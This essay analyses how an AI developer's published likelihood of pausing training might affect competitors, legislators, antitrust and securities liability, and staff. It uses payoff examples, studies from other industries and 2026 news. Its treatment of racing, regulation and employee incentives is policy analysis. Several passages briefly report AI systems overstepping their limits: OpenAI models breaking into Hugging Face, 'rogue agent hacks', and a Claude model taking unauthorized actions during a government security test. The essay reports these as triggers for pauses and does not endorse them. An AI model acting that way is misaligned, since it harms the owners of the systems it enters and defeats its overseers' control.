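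In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, Developer A's trailing competitors are the most likely to exploit its pause, though some of the pressure on them should ease as they catch up. But the participants were reacting to moves an opponent had already made, which are much harder to doubt than a forecast.

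### Would a low figure start a race?

In the example, announcing a low chance of pausing, such as 2%, changes a cautious rival's choice only if the rival had previously put the chance above 60%. Few people seem to have put Anthropic's chance that high before it dropped its implied commitment to pause. Williams and Freund doubted that it would pause, and the recorded odds on the play-money market were far below 60%. If rival executives held similar views, Anthropic's dropping the commitment gave them little new reason to speed up.

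Williams and Freund worry instead that if Anthropic now says its old commitments are unrealistic, other companies may feel free to weaken theirs, particularly on pausing deployment, without adding the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and many modeled theirs on it. A company could use Anthropic's statement as an excuse to weaken its commitments even if its estimate of Anthropic's behavior hadn't changed.

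Rivals can also copy a stricter policy. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund would like other companies to adopt the same clause. It would help a stronger standard spread after one company had set it, but would not require any company to set one first.

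In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky responds to the charge of encouraging a race by saying that some companies would treat a pause as an opportunity. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he thinks it is a mistake to get responsible developers to slow down when others won't. This concern is as old as responsible scaling policies. In 2023 METR, which evaluates AI models and worked with Karnofsky on the original idea, warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could.

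The disagreement therefore depends on which kind of rival matters most. A high figure is useful if it is believable and the company closest behind Developer A is cautious, but it is at best harmless if that company is opportunistic. A single opportunistic rival could also spoil the effect on cautious ones, since they have to worry about every competitor and not just Developer A.

Karnofsky's other reply is that the leader in a race is best placed to offer a draw. An offer, unlike a forecast, can be conditional. Suppose Developer A says it will pause for as long as its rival holds back, and resume if the rival speeds up. The rival can no longer get 10 by racing during a pause, because the pause would end. It would now get 6 for holding back and 3 for racing, so even the opportunistic company holds back.

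The conditional offer works only if Developer A would really pause and would quickly notice a breach. The longer a rival can hide its progress, the less the offer restrains it. If the rival could race unseen for a fraction f of the period, its expected payoff would be 10f + 3(1 − f), which is more than 6 once f passes about 43%.

Amodei is more hopeful about setting an example. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because companies compete for staff, customers and good publicity. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, and that staying in the lead accelerates the field.

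The eleven frameworks that followed Anthropic's give some support to this account, but writing a policy delays a company's work far less than stopping a training run does. A practice that attracts engineers without slowing the company down should spread easily. If a long pause impresses recruits, competitors have a reason to copy it, but the delay gives them a stronger reason not to.

### Announced plans in three older industries

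AI developers have not published figures for how likely they are to pause, so the measured evidence has to come from other industries, where rivals sometimes followed an announced plan and sometimes gave way to it.

American carmakers used to announce their monthly production plans as early as six months ahead and revise them as the month approached. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, used announcements from 1965 to 1995 to test whether one company's plan affected its competitors' later revisions and eventual output. When one company announced a large plan, the others revised theirs upward and ended up building more cars. If they had seen the plan mainly as a threat to flood the market, they should have cut back. The results fit the view that the plans revealed information about demand, which mattered to every carmaker.

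The closest equivalent for AI would be a developer announcing a high likelihood of pausing and rivals taking it as information about a shared danger. But carmakers learned fairly soon whether their competitors' plans had been accurate, and they had hundreds of months to learn how much to trust those plans. A yearly forecast of an unusual event would build up such a record very slowly.

Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied larger and less reversible decisions. North American paper companies announced new capacity well before they were committed to building it, and the study examined why they completed some projects and abandoned others. In less concentrated product markets, a company was more likely to abandon its project after a competitor's unexpected announcement, presumably because the market had room for only so much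 new capacity. Christensen and Caves did not find the same deterrent effect in concentrated markets.

If rivals hold back when a company announces an expansion, they may also expand when one announces a retreat, as an opportunistic AI company would. The paper-industry study did not test this because it covered only announcements of growth. The deterrent effect was also absent in highly concentrated markets, and frontier AI is highly concentrated.

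Airlines are the closest case because they talked about restraint. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, used the text of US airlines' calls with investors to identify when the older "legacy" carriers discussed "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding seats. They then compared this with the number of seats on each route. When all the legacy airlines on a route discussed capacity discipline, they offered about 2% fewer seats there.

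The reduction appeared only when all the airlines were talking this way at the same time. Aryal and colleagues also tested whether each airline had just been telling investors about cuts it would have made anyway, and concluded that this could not explain the result. One developer publishing a likelihood of pausing is like one airline talking alone, so the study gives no reason to expect the developer's rivals to follow. Several developers publishing high likelihoods together might have more effect. But airlines that cut seats can charge higher fares almost at once, while a developer that pauses gives up revenue now for a reduction in risk that it shares with everyone.

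### How competitors responded in 2026

The statements and halts of 2026 are harder to interpret, since each came amid security incidents and political pressure. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. In a report published a day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face, which Altman said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Three months after Anthropic's statement, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with his staff. The break-in seems to have influenced OpenAI much more than anything Anthropic had said.

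OpenAI's rivals did not immediately promise to match the halt it announced on August 18. Anthropic had said four days earlier, according to Axios, that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, and it kept to that position. In the same week Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay calling for superintelligent AI to be spread as widely as possible among individuals. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) presented the essay as nearly the opposite of OpenAI's halt. But the essay is weak evidence of how Meta responded, because a piece of that length was probably well under way before OpenAI's announcement.

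Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had acted after two incidents disclosed in late July, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. Some people in the industry credited an employees' letter on pacing.

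Around September 1, Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks that had probably begun before August 18. If so, OpenAI's announcement cannot have caused the pause, but it may well have affected Anthropic's decision to disclose it. Nolan observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. This kind of publicity can spread quickly among rivals even if it barely changes how fast they train.

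Siddiqui reported that when Altman raised a coordinated pause with his staff in September, he acknowledged that competitors might refuse. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. These remarks suggest that the company is cautious and would slow down if it could count on its rivals to do the same.

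The situation is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. That describes the opportunistic rival, and no assurance about Developer A's plans will make it hold back. The cautious rival will hold back if the assurance is sufficiently convincing. Executives at either kind of company have an incentive to sound cautious, so their remarks to staff and reporters can't show which kind of rival a company is.

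The quickest response to a statement came on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed within another hour and a half, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening. Given how quickly they replied, the three men were fairly clearly responding to the essay, though the political pressure that week gave them other reasons to agree. They endorsed slower development in general, and Hassabis added that the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves without waiting for the government.

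A formal agreement followed on September 29, when leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, independent auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In his model, the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up as before.

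Anthropic's November delay is a better test of how rivals respond to restraint, since by Amodei's account no incident prompted it. OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), but it is too soon to tell whether any competitor will also delay a training run or will use the six weeks to get ahead. Outsiders might not find out for months. Amodei evidently did not want to rely on rivals following his example, because his essay also asked for laws to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

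### Why announcing restraint raises antitrust questions

The conditional offer could restrain even an opportunistic rival, but it is also the kind of statement most likely to worry an antitrust lawyer. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is one of the plainest examples. A company may generally decide on its own to produce less. But if companies announce restraint in public and then all practice it, a court may have to decide whether they made separate decisions or reached an understanding. The US Justice Department began investigating airlines in 2015 over possible coordination of this kind.

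A company can face legal action for publicly proposing terms to a rival, even if the rival doesn't accept them. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had described, on a call with investors, the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only major competitor. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled.

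By that standard, Developer A's bare forecast of 20% is fairly safe, since it describes the company's own plans and contains no request to anyone else. "We would put it at 80% if our two main rivals also stopped" sounds much more like an offer. An explicit scheme such as *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by GovAI, would go further still. Under it, a developer would stop certain work whenever its model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then be notified and stop related work too, until they had met agreed safety conditions. The first of the scheme's four versions is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure.

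A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members because it said cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument, although they might do better if they presented their agreement as a narrow technical standard.

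These questions reached the courts nine days after the four chief executives and founders had publicly agreed on pacing. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on September 21 that a lawsuit accuses the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public statements that happen to match will not be enough.

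Amodei had acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect the companies' market position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), written by critics of large technology companies, called the request a ruse.

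Many antitrust specialists think the companies can do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that several existing routes leave room for it, with differing degrees of legal protection and oversight. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of experts in November, most opposed a special exemption but saw value in official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One suggested working through a standard-setting organization. Others favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

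If a developer publishes its likelihood of pausing before any such guidance arrives, its lawyers would probably advise it to give one unconditional number and not to say what it would do if its rivals paused too. But including that condition might persuade an opportunistic rival to hold back, so omitting it would make the announcement legally safer but less likely to slow the race.

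## Does a high figure weaken the case for regulation?

Legislators considering a law on pauses have to judge how much it would change what developers do. If they believe Developer A is very likely to halt a dangerous training run voluntarily, a law requiring this looks like a lot of trouble for little gain. A developer that dislikes the law therefore has a reason to announce a high figure. But the same figure could make a law easier to pass, by suggesting that at least one company considers pausing practical.

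### How voluntary restraint can forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a similar problem in pollution control. Consumers campaign for a law only if its improvement on companies' existing behavior would be worth the time and money a campaign takes. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily cutting pollution first, until a law would add too little to justify one. They needn't cut as much as the law would have required.

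Companies usually keep newcomers out of their market by making entry less attractive, but in this model they keep consumers out of politics by treating them better. Everyone can benefit, because consumers get part of what they wanted and nobody has to pay for a political fight.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied American companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. When membership rose, companies released less. The finding supports the idea that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, though it doesn't show that their restraint prevented one.

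The companies in the model cut their pollution before consumers decide whether to campaign. Developer A would make a much smaller sacrifice by publishing a likelihood of pausing, because it would only be forecasting its restraint. Legislators have the usual reasons to discount a self-interested forecast.

### A legislator's calculation

Suppose a law requiring pauses would take 10 units of political effort to pass. The law would avert 30 units of harm if Developer A would not pause voluntarily, and none if the developer would. If legislators think the chance of a voluntary pause is p, they expect the law to avert 30(1 − p) units of harm. This exceeds the 10 units of effort only if p is below two thirds.

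If Developer A announces a 20% chance of pausing and legislators believe it, they expect the law to avert 24 units of harm, which makes it well worth the effort. If it announces 70% and they believe that, they expect the law to avert only 9 units, and they drop it. If the true chance was 20% all along, dropping the law leaves the public 14 units worse off.

Few announcements would move legislators that far. In the earlier Bayesian example, a published figure of 40% raised a listener's estimate only from 21.5% to 26.5%. The law's expected benefit would fall from about 23.6 units to 22.1, which would matter only if the law was barely worth passing. For instance, a law that took 22.5 units of effort would no longer be worth passing after the announcement.

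The calculation assumes that a voluntary pause would avert as much harm as the law. But Developer A is forecasting a halt of at least 30 days, while a law might apply for years. If a 30-day halt averted only a third of the harm, the law would avert another 20 units even if Developer A was certain to pause, so it would be worth passing whatever figure Developer A announced.

The case for a law also depends on other developers. Suppose the 30 units of harm are spread evenly over three companies, and legislators are sure that Developer A will pause and that its two rivals won't. The law still averts 20 units, so Developer A can't prevent its passage alone. If legislators think each company is 70% likely to pause, they expect the law to avert only 9 units, and they drop it.

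A high figure could even strengthen the case for a law if legislators took it as a sign of danger. Suppose Developer A explained that it might have to pause because its latest test results were worrying, and legislators raised their estimate of the harm from 30 units to 36. If they believed the chance of a pause was 26.5%, they would expect the law to avert about 26.5 units, more than before the announcement. A developer that wanted to forestall a law would therefore do better to publish its figure without an explanation, although an explanation would help it influence a cautious rival.

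Legislators can also use a twelve-month forecast as a convenient reason to do nothing for twelve months. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modeled regulation, self-regulation and boycotts together over time, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Waiting is sensible if the danger is distant and the law would be expensive to administer, but it could be a serious mistake if the harm might come within the year.

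### Experiments on voluntary environmental programs

Whether people respond to voluntary restraint this way is partly an empirical question. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists (reached with help from the conservation organization Audubon) and government officials. They tested how each group responded to companies' voluntary programs to limit their environmental damage.

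Relatively modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is striking, because activists might have been expected to see a modest program as a tactic, and officials know more than most people about how companies lobby. Malhotra and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

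That last result fits the example with three developers, in which one company's restraint leaves most of the harm for a law to prevent. A single developer's figure resembles a program with one member, while the White House accord of September 2026 looks much more like an industry-wide program. If the environmental result applies here too, even an accord that doesn't slow anyone down could reduce demand for a law more than a very high figure from Developer A would.

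There are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over fully. The experiments were about programs in which companies commit to act, and a 40% chance of acting is a weaker offer. People may also be less willing to rely on voluntary action when a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible. Legislators vote under pressure from donors, party leaders and lobbyists, which an experiment on attitudes can't reproduce.

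### When company practice becomes law

Holden Karnofsky hoped for almost the opposite effect when he worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He expected governments to treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum and build on them if the political will to reduce AI risk proved strong. Otherwise, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

He still thinks that company practice can lead to law. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that in the present political climate, governments will find it much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them does. In his experience of policy discussions, officials care enormously whether companies can adopt a safety practice without unduly slowing the industry. A company that has adopted the practice and kept growing is evidence that they can.

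There is good evidence for this in the case of published safety frameworks. Williams and Freund describe companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for the most capable models. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic had published such a framework more than two years earlier, and other developers had followed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a further document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its existing practices matched the Californian law and the EU's code of practice.

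Pausing has been much harder to turn into law. Karnofsky doesn't think governments have come close to requiring developers to pause under particular circumstances, though California came closer than he suggests. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they weigh catastrophic risk when deciding whether to deploy a model, but leaves the decision to them.

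The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to proceeding with a model's development, release or use only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first take appropriate measures, which may include withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market. Anthropic's original policy implied a similar commitment. Anthropic later dropped that implied pledge, but it remained subject to the code's version in Europe because it had signed the code. But signing is voluntary, and each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which makes the commitment much easier to meet than a fixed rule.

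In the legislator's example, established practice reduces the political effort needed to pass a law. Suppose Developer A's high figure convinces wavering legislators that pausing is feasible, and the effort falls from 10 units to 5. The law is then worth passing if legislators believe the chance of a voluntary pause is below five sixths. At a believed 70%, the law averts 9 units of harm, which would not have justified 10 units of effort but does justify 5. Each ten points that the figure adds to the believed chance of a pause reduces the law's benefit by 3 units, so the figure helps the case for the law only if it saves more than 3 units of effort for every ten points it adds.

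Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. An actual halt would probably do more than a forecast to show that pausing is feasible. OpenAI's two-week stop in August 2026 showed that a leading company could interrupt some of its training and stay in business, but it is much weaker evidence that a company could survive a halt lasting months.

Karnofsky now puts most of his hope in practices that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Governments could gradually make these practices compulsory. Pausing doesn't fit this strategy well, because it slows a company down.

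### How officials might read a low figure

A low figure should strengthen the case for a law, at least in the legislator's example, because the law would make more difference. When Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause in February 2026, Karnofsky considered how regulators might react. He was writing about a withdrawn commitment, but a developer that published a likelihood of 2% would raise the same questions.

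Regulators might conclude that companies' safety standards were empty talk. Companies would still be describing what it would take to make AI safe, but they would have no plans to do it themselves, so there would be little point in basing policy on what they said. Or regulators might conclude that Anthropic could not keep risks low without regulation, that existing transparency rules were not enough, and that governments could not leave safety to companies.

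Karnofsky thought both conclusions were mostly true. No company was planning to meet the standards alone, whatever its policy implied, so he saw little value in keeping regulators from noticing. This is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't show which conclusion regulators would act on, and the two have opposite effects on a law's chances of passing.

In the example, legislators would have to cut their estimate of the harm by about two thirds before they dropped the law out of cynicism. If they believe that Developer A has a 2% chance of pausing, they expect the law to avert 29.4 units of harm. Suppose they then halve their estimate of the harm, reasoning that a company that really feared its own models would be more willing to stop. They would still expect the law to avert 14.7 units, which is worth the 10 units of effort. But cynicism could also raise the effort required,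 because opponents could point out that even the most safety-minded company found the standard unworkable.

Williams and Freund also worry that a decision to proceed despite high risk would cause less alarm under Anthropic's new policy than under its old one. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulatory intervention, and an actual pause could have pushed others to act. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report that found the risk unacceptably high and explain why it was going ahead anyway. They argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pressing harder for regulation than it has been.

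Officials' actions since February 2026 don't clearly favor either of Karnofsky's predictions. The Trump administration was unwilling to leave everything to the companies. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it restricted frontier models and released them selectively in the two months before late July, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities resembled those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic. The administration was reacting to what the models could do, and would have had the same reason to act if Anthropic had kept its pledge.

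By contrast, President Trump's embrace of self-policing in the September accord suggests that voluntary restraint may have made a law seem less urgent. But his administration had shown little interest in laws to slow AI development before the accord, so the accord may not have changed its position.

When the companies asked for an antitrust exemption, saying it would let them slow down together, officials dismissed the request as self-serving. This suggests that officials in Washington might be at least as suspicious of a high figure as of a low one. If a developer announced a 70% chance of pausing in the hope of heading off a law, officials might not believe it enough to change their plans.

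### Who should decide the pace

In June 2026 the two leading American developers published different views on who should be able to slow AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, discussed the possibility that AI systems would soon design and train their own successors. Favaro and Clark called for an option to pause so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up.

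Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed that let developers verify each other's restraint, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If there were a 5% chance of both conditions being met within a year, and an 80% chance that Anthropic would then pause, the chance of a pause by this route would be only 4%. A legislator who heard the 80% without the conditions would greatly overestimate how likely the company was to pause.

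Meeting the conditions would be difficult. Favaro and Clark wrote that several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and a company that kept going in secret could take the lead. The parties would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark noted that the world had built verification systems for other technologies, including under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but this had taken decades. One laboratory could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would do little except change which company was ahead.

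OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) argued that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI innovation, not any single laboratory, company or special interest group. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented this as a different approach from Anthropic's. Altman also urged governments that month to lead and not to cede their responsibilities to AI laboratories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance Instead of Ceding Responsibilities* (2026).

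OpenAI published the blueprint at a good time to influence legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on frontier AI, in the week that Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside a bipartisan draft bill called the Great American AI Act.

The blueprint's details give the government less control over the pace of development than its principles suggest. Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also give policymakers the information they needed to make decisions about the pace. But the blueprint doesn't propose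 a power to halt a training run, so Congress would have to create one separately.

OpenAI also wanted the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Until then, it supported states passing matching laws, which would amount to a national standard and spare developers from complying with many different rules. If Congress accepted the whole package, though, states could no longer require pauses, and the federal government would not require them either.

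The companies' positions moved closer together within a week. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) supported an international organization to coordinate leading AI projects, partly to let the world slow frontier development when needed. Like Anthropic, they described a slowdown that others would join. Neither company gave an unconditional likelihood of pausing alone.

For a legislator, both positions are mostly reasons to act. If Anthropic expects to pause only when it can verify that others have paused too, a law or treaty that created the means of verification could make a pause more likely. The simple example leaves this out because it treats a voluntary pause and a law as substitutes. And if OpenAI believes that governments should set the pace, its silence about its own plans gives legislators little reason to think a law is unnecessary. But companies risk little by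 holding these positions while no such law is close to passing. How hard they lobbied for a specific bill with a power to halt training would be better evidence of their sincerity.

### Legal liability for a stated likelihood

A law that punishes developers for making up the figure can also give legislators more reason to trust it. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Developer A's announced likelihood of halting a run for safety reasons would plausibly count as a statement about managing that risk, although no court seems to have considered this.

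An honest 20% estimate wouldn't become false if the year passed without a pause, and SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. The company would be in much more trouble if it published 20% while an internal memo put the chance at 2%, or if its board had already ruled out pausing under any conditions.

Only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company, so the fine alone would barely discourage exaggeration. An investigation might do more, since it could uncover the internal memo.

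The law treats a pledge more strictly than a forecast. A large developer can face penalties for failing to follow its own published framework, so a promise to pause would become enforceable if the company included it in that framework. The company could still revise the framework, but it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the company only states how likely it is to pause, there is nothing for it to comply with. Developers may also keep their more ambitious promises outside the framework the law covers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The duty to comply probably wouldn't cover a promise to pause that appears only in a voluntary policy, but the ban on misleading statements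 would.

Securities law could be much more expensive. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public, and The Philadelphia Inquirer described it and OpenAI as racing to sell shares. American law prohibits companies from misleading investors about material facts, including when they sell shares privately. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Suppose a month-long halt of the largest training run would take 10% off the value of a trillion-dollar company. A 20% chance of such a halt would mean an expected loss of $20 billion, which investors would surely want to know about.

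A 1995 statute generally lets listed companies defeat private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they identified the forecasts as forward-looking statements and included meaningful warnings. Statements about management's plans count as forward-looking, so a likelihood of pausing should qualify. But the statute doesn't protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and it generally doesn't cover companies that haven't started filing public reports. A developer would therefore have the least protection for its figure around its offering, when investors would be most eager to hear it.

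Before a company files to go public, American law restricts publicity that could stir up interest in its shares. A private company can keep releasing the kind of factual business information it normally releases, but this exception doesn't cover forecasts. Its lawyers might well therefore advise it to delay publishing a likelihood of pausing until after the sale.

If a company includes a figure in its share offering documents, it can be liable for a material misstatement even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an honestly held opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If Developer A gave its 20% estimate in good faith but didn't mention that its tests had already come close to the level that would trigger a pause, investors might have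 a claim.

Vague warnings can also be legally risky. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over warnings that presented the misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk when it had already happened. After the halts of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to be careful about saying in a prospectus that they "may" one day have to interrupt training for safety reasons.

These rules make it riskier for a company to tell officials one thing and investors another. If Developer A announced a 70% chance of pausing while legislators were debating a bill, and then told investors in its prospectus that an interruption was unlikely, at least one of the statements would look misleading. The attorney general could use the prospectus to challenge the announcement, and shareholders could do the reverse.

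## How do employees respond to the figure?

Developer A's employees can judge its announced 20% likelihood of pausing better than any outsider, because they see its test results and hear its managers argue. The company also can't train its models without them. Publishing the figure can affect who joins, who stays, and what staff demand.

A high announced likelihood of pausing could make some employees more likely to stay and others more likely to leave. Suppose Developer A has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are mainly worried about AI risk and 700 mainly want to build better models. In an ordinary year, 15% of the worried group and 10% of the others leave, a total of 115 people. After Developer A publishes a high figure, those rates change to 10% and 14%, and 128 people leave. That is 13 more than usual, but the worried group now makes up 31% of the remaining researchers instead of 29%. Nobody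 has measured these rates at an AI company.

### Why a pause threatens employees' pay

A sudden pause would leave many of the people who train frontier models with little to do, and some would fear for their jobs. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay whose writer claims no inside knowledge of the companies, argues that these researchers are also the best placed to resist a pause. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they can rally colleagues, and they could take their skills and inside information to a rival that hadn't paused. A company that expected this would have a strong reason never to pause. If it paused anyway, it would lose staff to its competitors, which might help them reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

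The essay compares the possible backlash to the one at OpenAI in November 2023, after its board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. One of several possible motives may have been financial, since the dismissal had put a planned sale of the employees' shares in doubt. OpenAI's halts in 2026 led to no similar reported revolt, but they were short or partial, and the company kept selling its products.

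One commenter on the essay thought it extremely important that companies pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, rather than a share of future profits. Another suggested buying back the shares that employees already own.

An employee shareholder's expected loss from a possible pause depends on how long the pause would last. Suppose an engineer at Developer A owns shares worth $2 million, and a 30-day halt would take 10% off the company's value. A 20% chance of that halt would cost her $40,000 on average. A 20% chance of a longer pause that halved the company's value would cost her $200,000. Options, which give their owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price, are riskier than shares. An option to buy a $100 share for $80 would bring a profit of $20, and a 10% fall in the share price would halve that profit.

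Most of that loss comes from the possibility of a pause and would exist even if Developer A had announced nothing. If a high figure raised the engineer's estimate by five percentage points, as it did for the listener in the earlier Bayesian example, her expected loss would grow by only $10,000 for a short pause or $50,000 for a long one. Few people with $2 million in shares would change jobs over $10,000. A high figure should therefore trouble staff much more if they think the company might stop for a year than if it has clearly defined a pause of about a month.

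The essay's first remedy is to give employees notice. A company could run an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause and tell staff if a pause within the next year becomes likely. It could also keep a current plan for reassigning people and offer paid leave to those who were unhappy. In the discussion that followed, one participant proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if training stopped. Another thought reassignment would be easier than it sounds, because software companies often move people between very different teams, and those who keep servers running or prepare data could continue much as before.

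Anthropic similarly promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training.

Developer A's public figure would give staff some notice of a pause, but advance warning can also lead people to leave sooner. An engineer who hears in January that a pause is likely by autumn can look for another job while her shares are still worth a lot. An internal prediction market would create another problem if its price differed from the public figure. If staff were trading at 3% while the company was announcing 20%, a regulator or a shareholder's lawyer would want the market price as evidence.

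A company could also ask its staff. In an earlier online discussion about Anthropic, one participant proposed an anonymous survey asking its engineers how likely they would be to stop work for two years on full pay if Dario Amodei asked them to and the alternative was dismissal. The answers would help show whether a long pause was practical, which managers would need to know before giving an honest figure.

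### Field experiments on employers' stated aims

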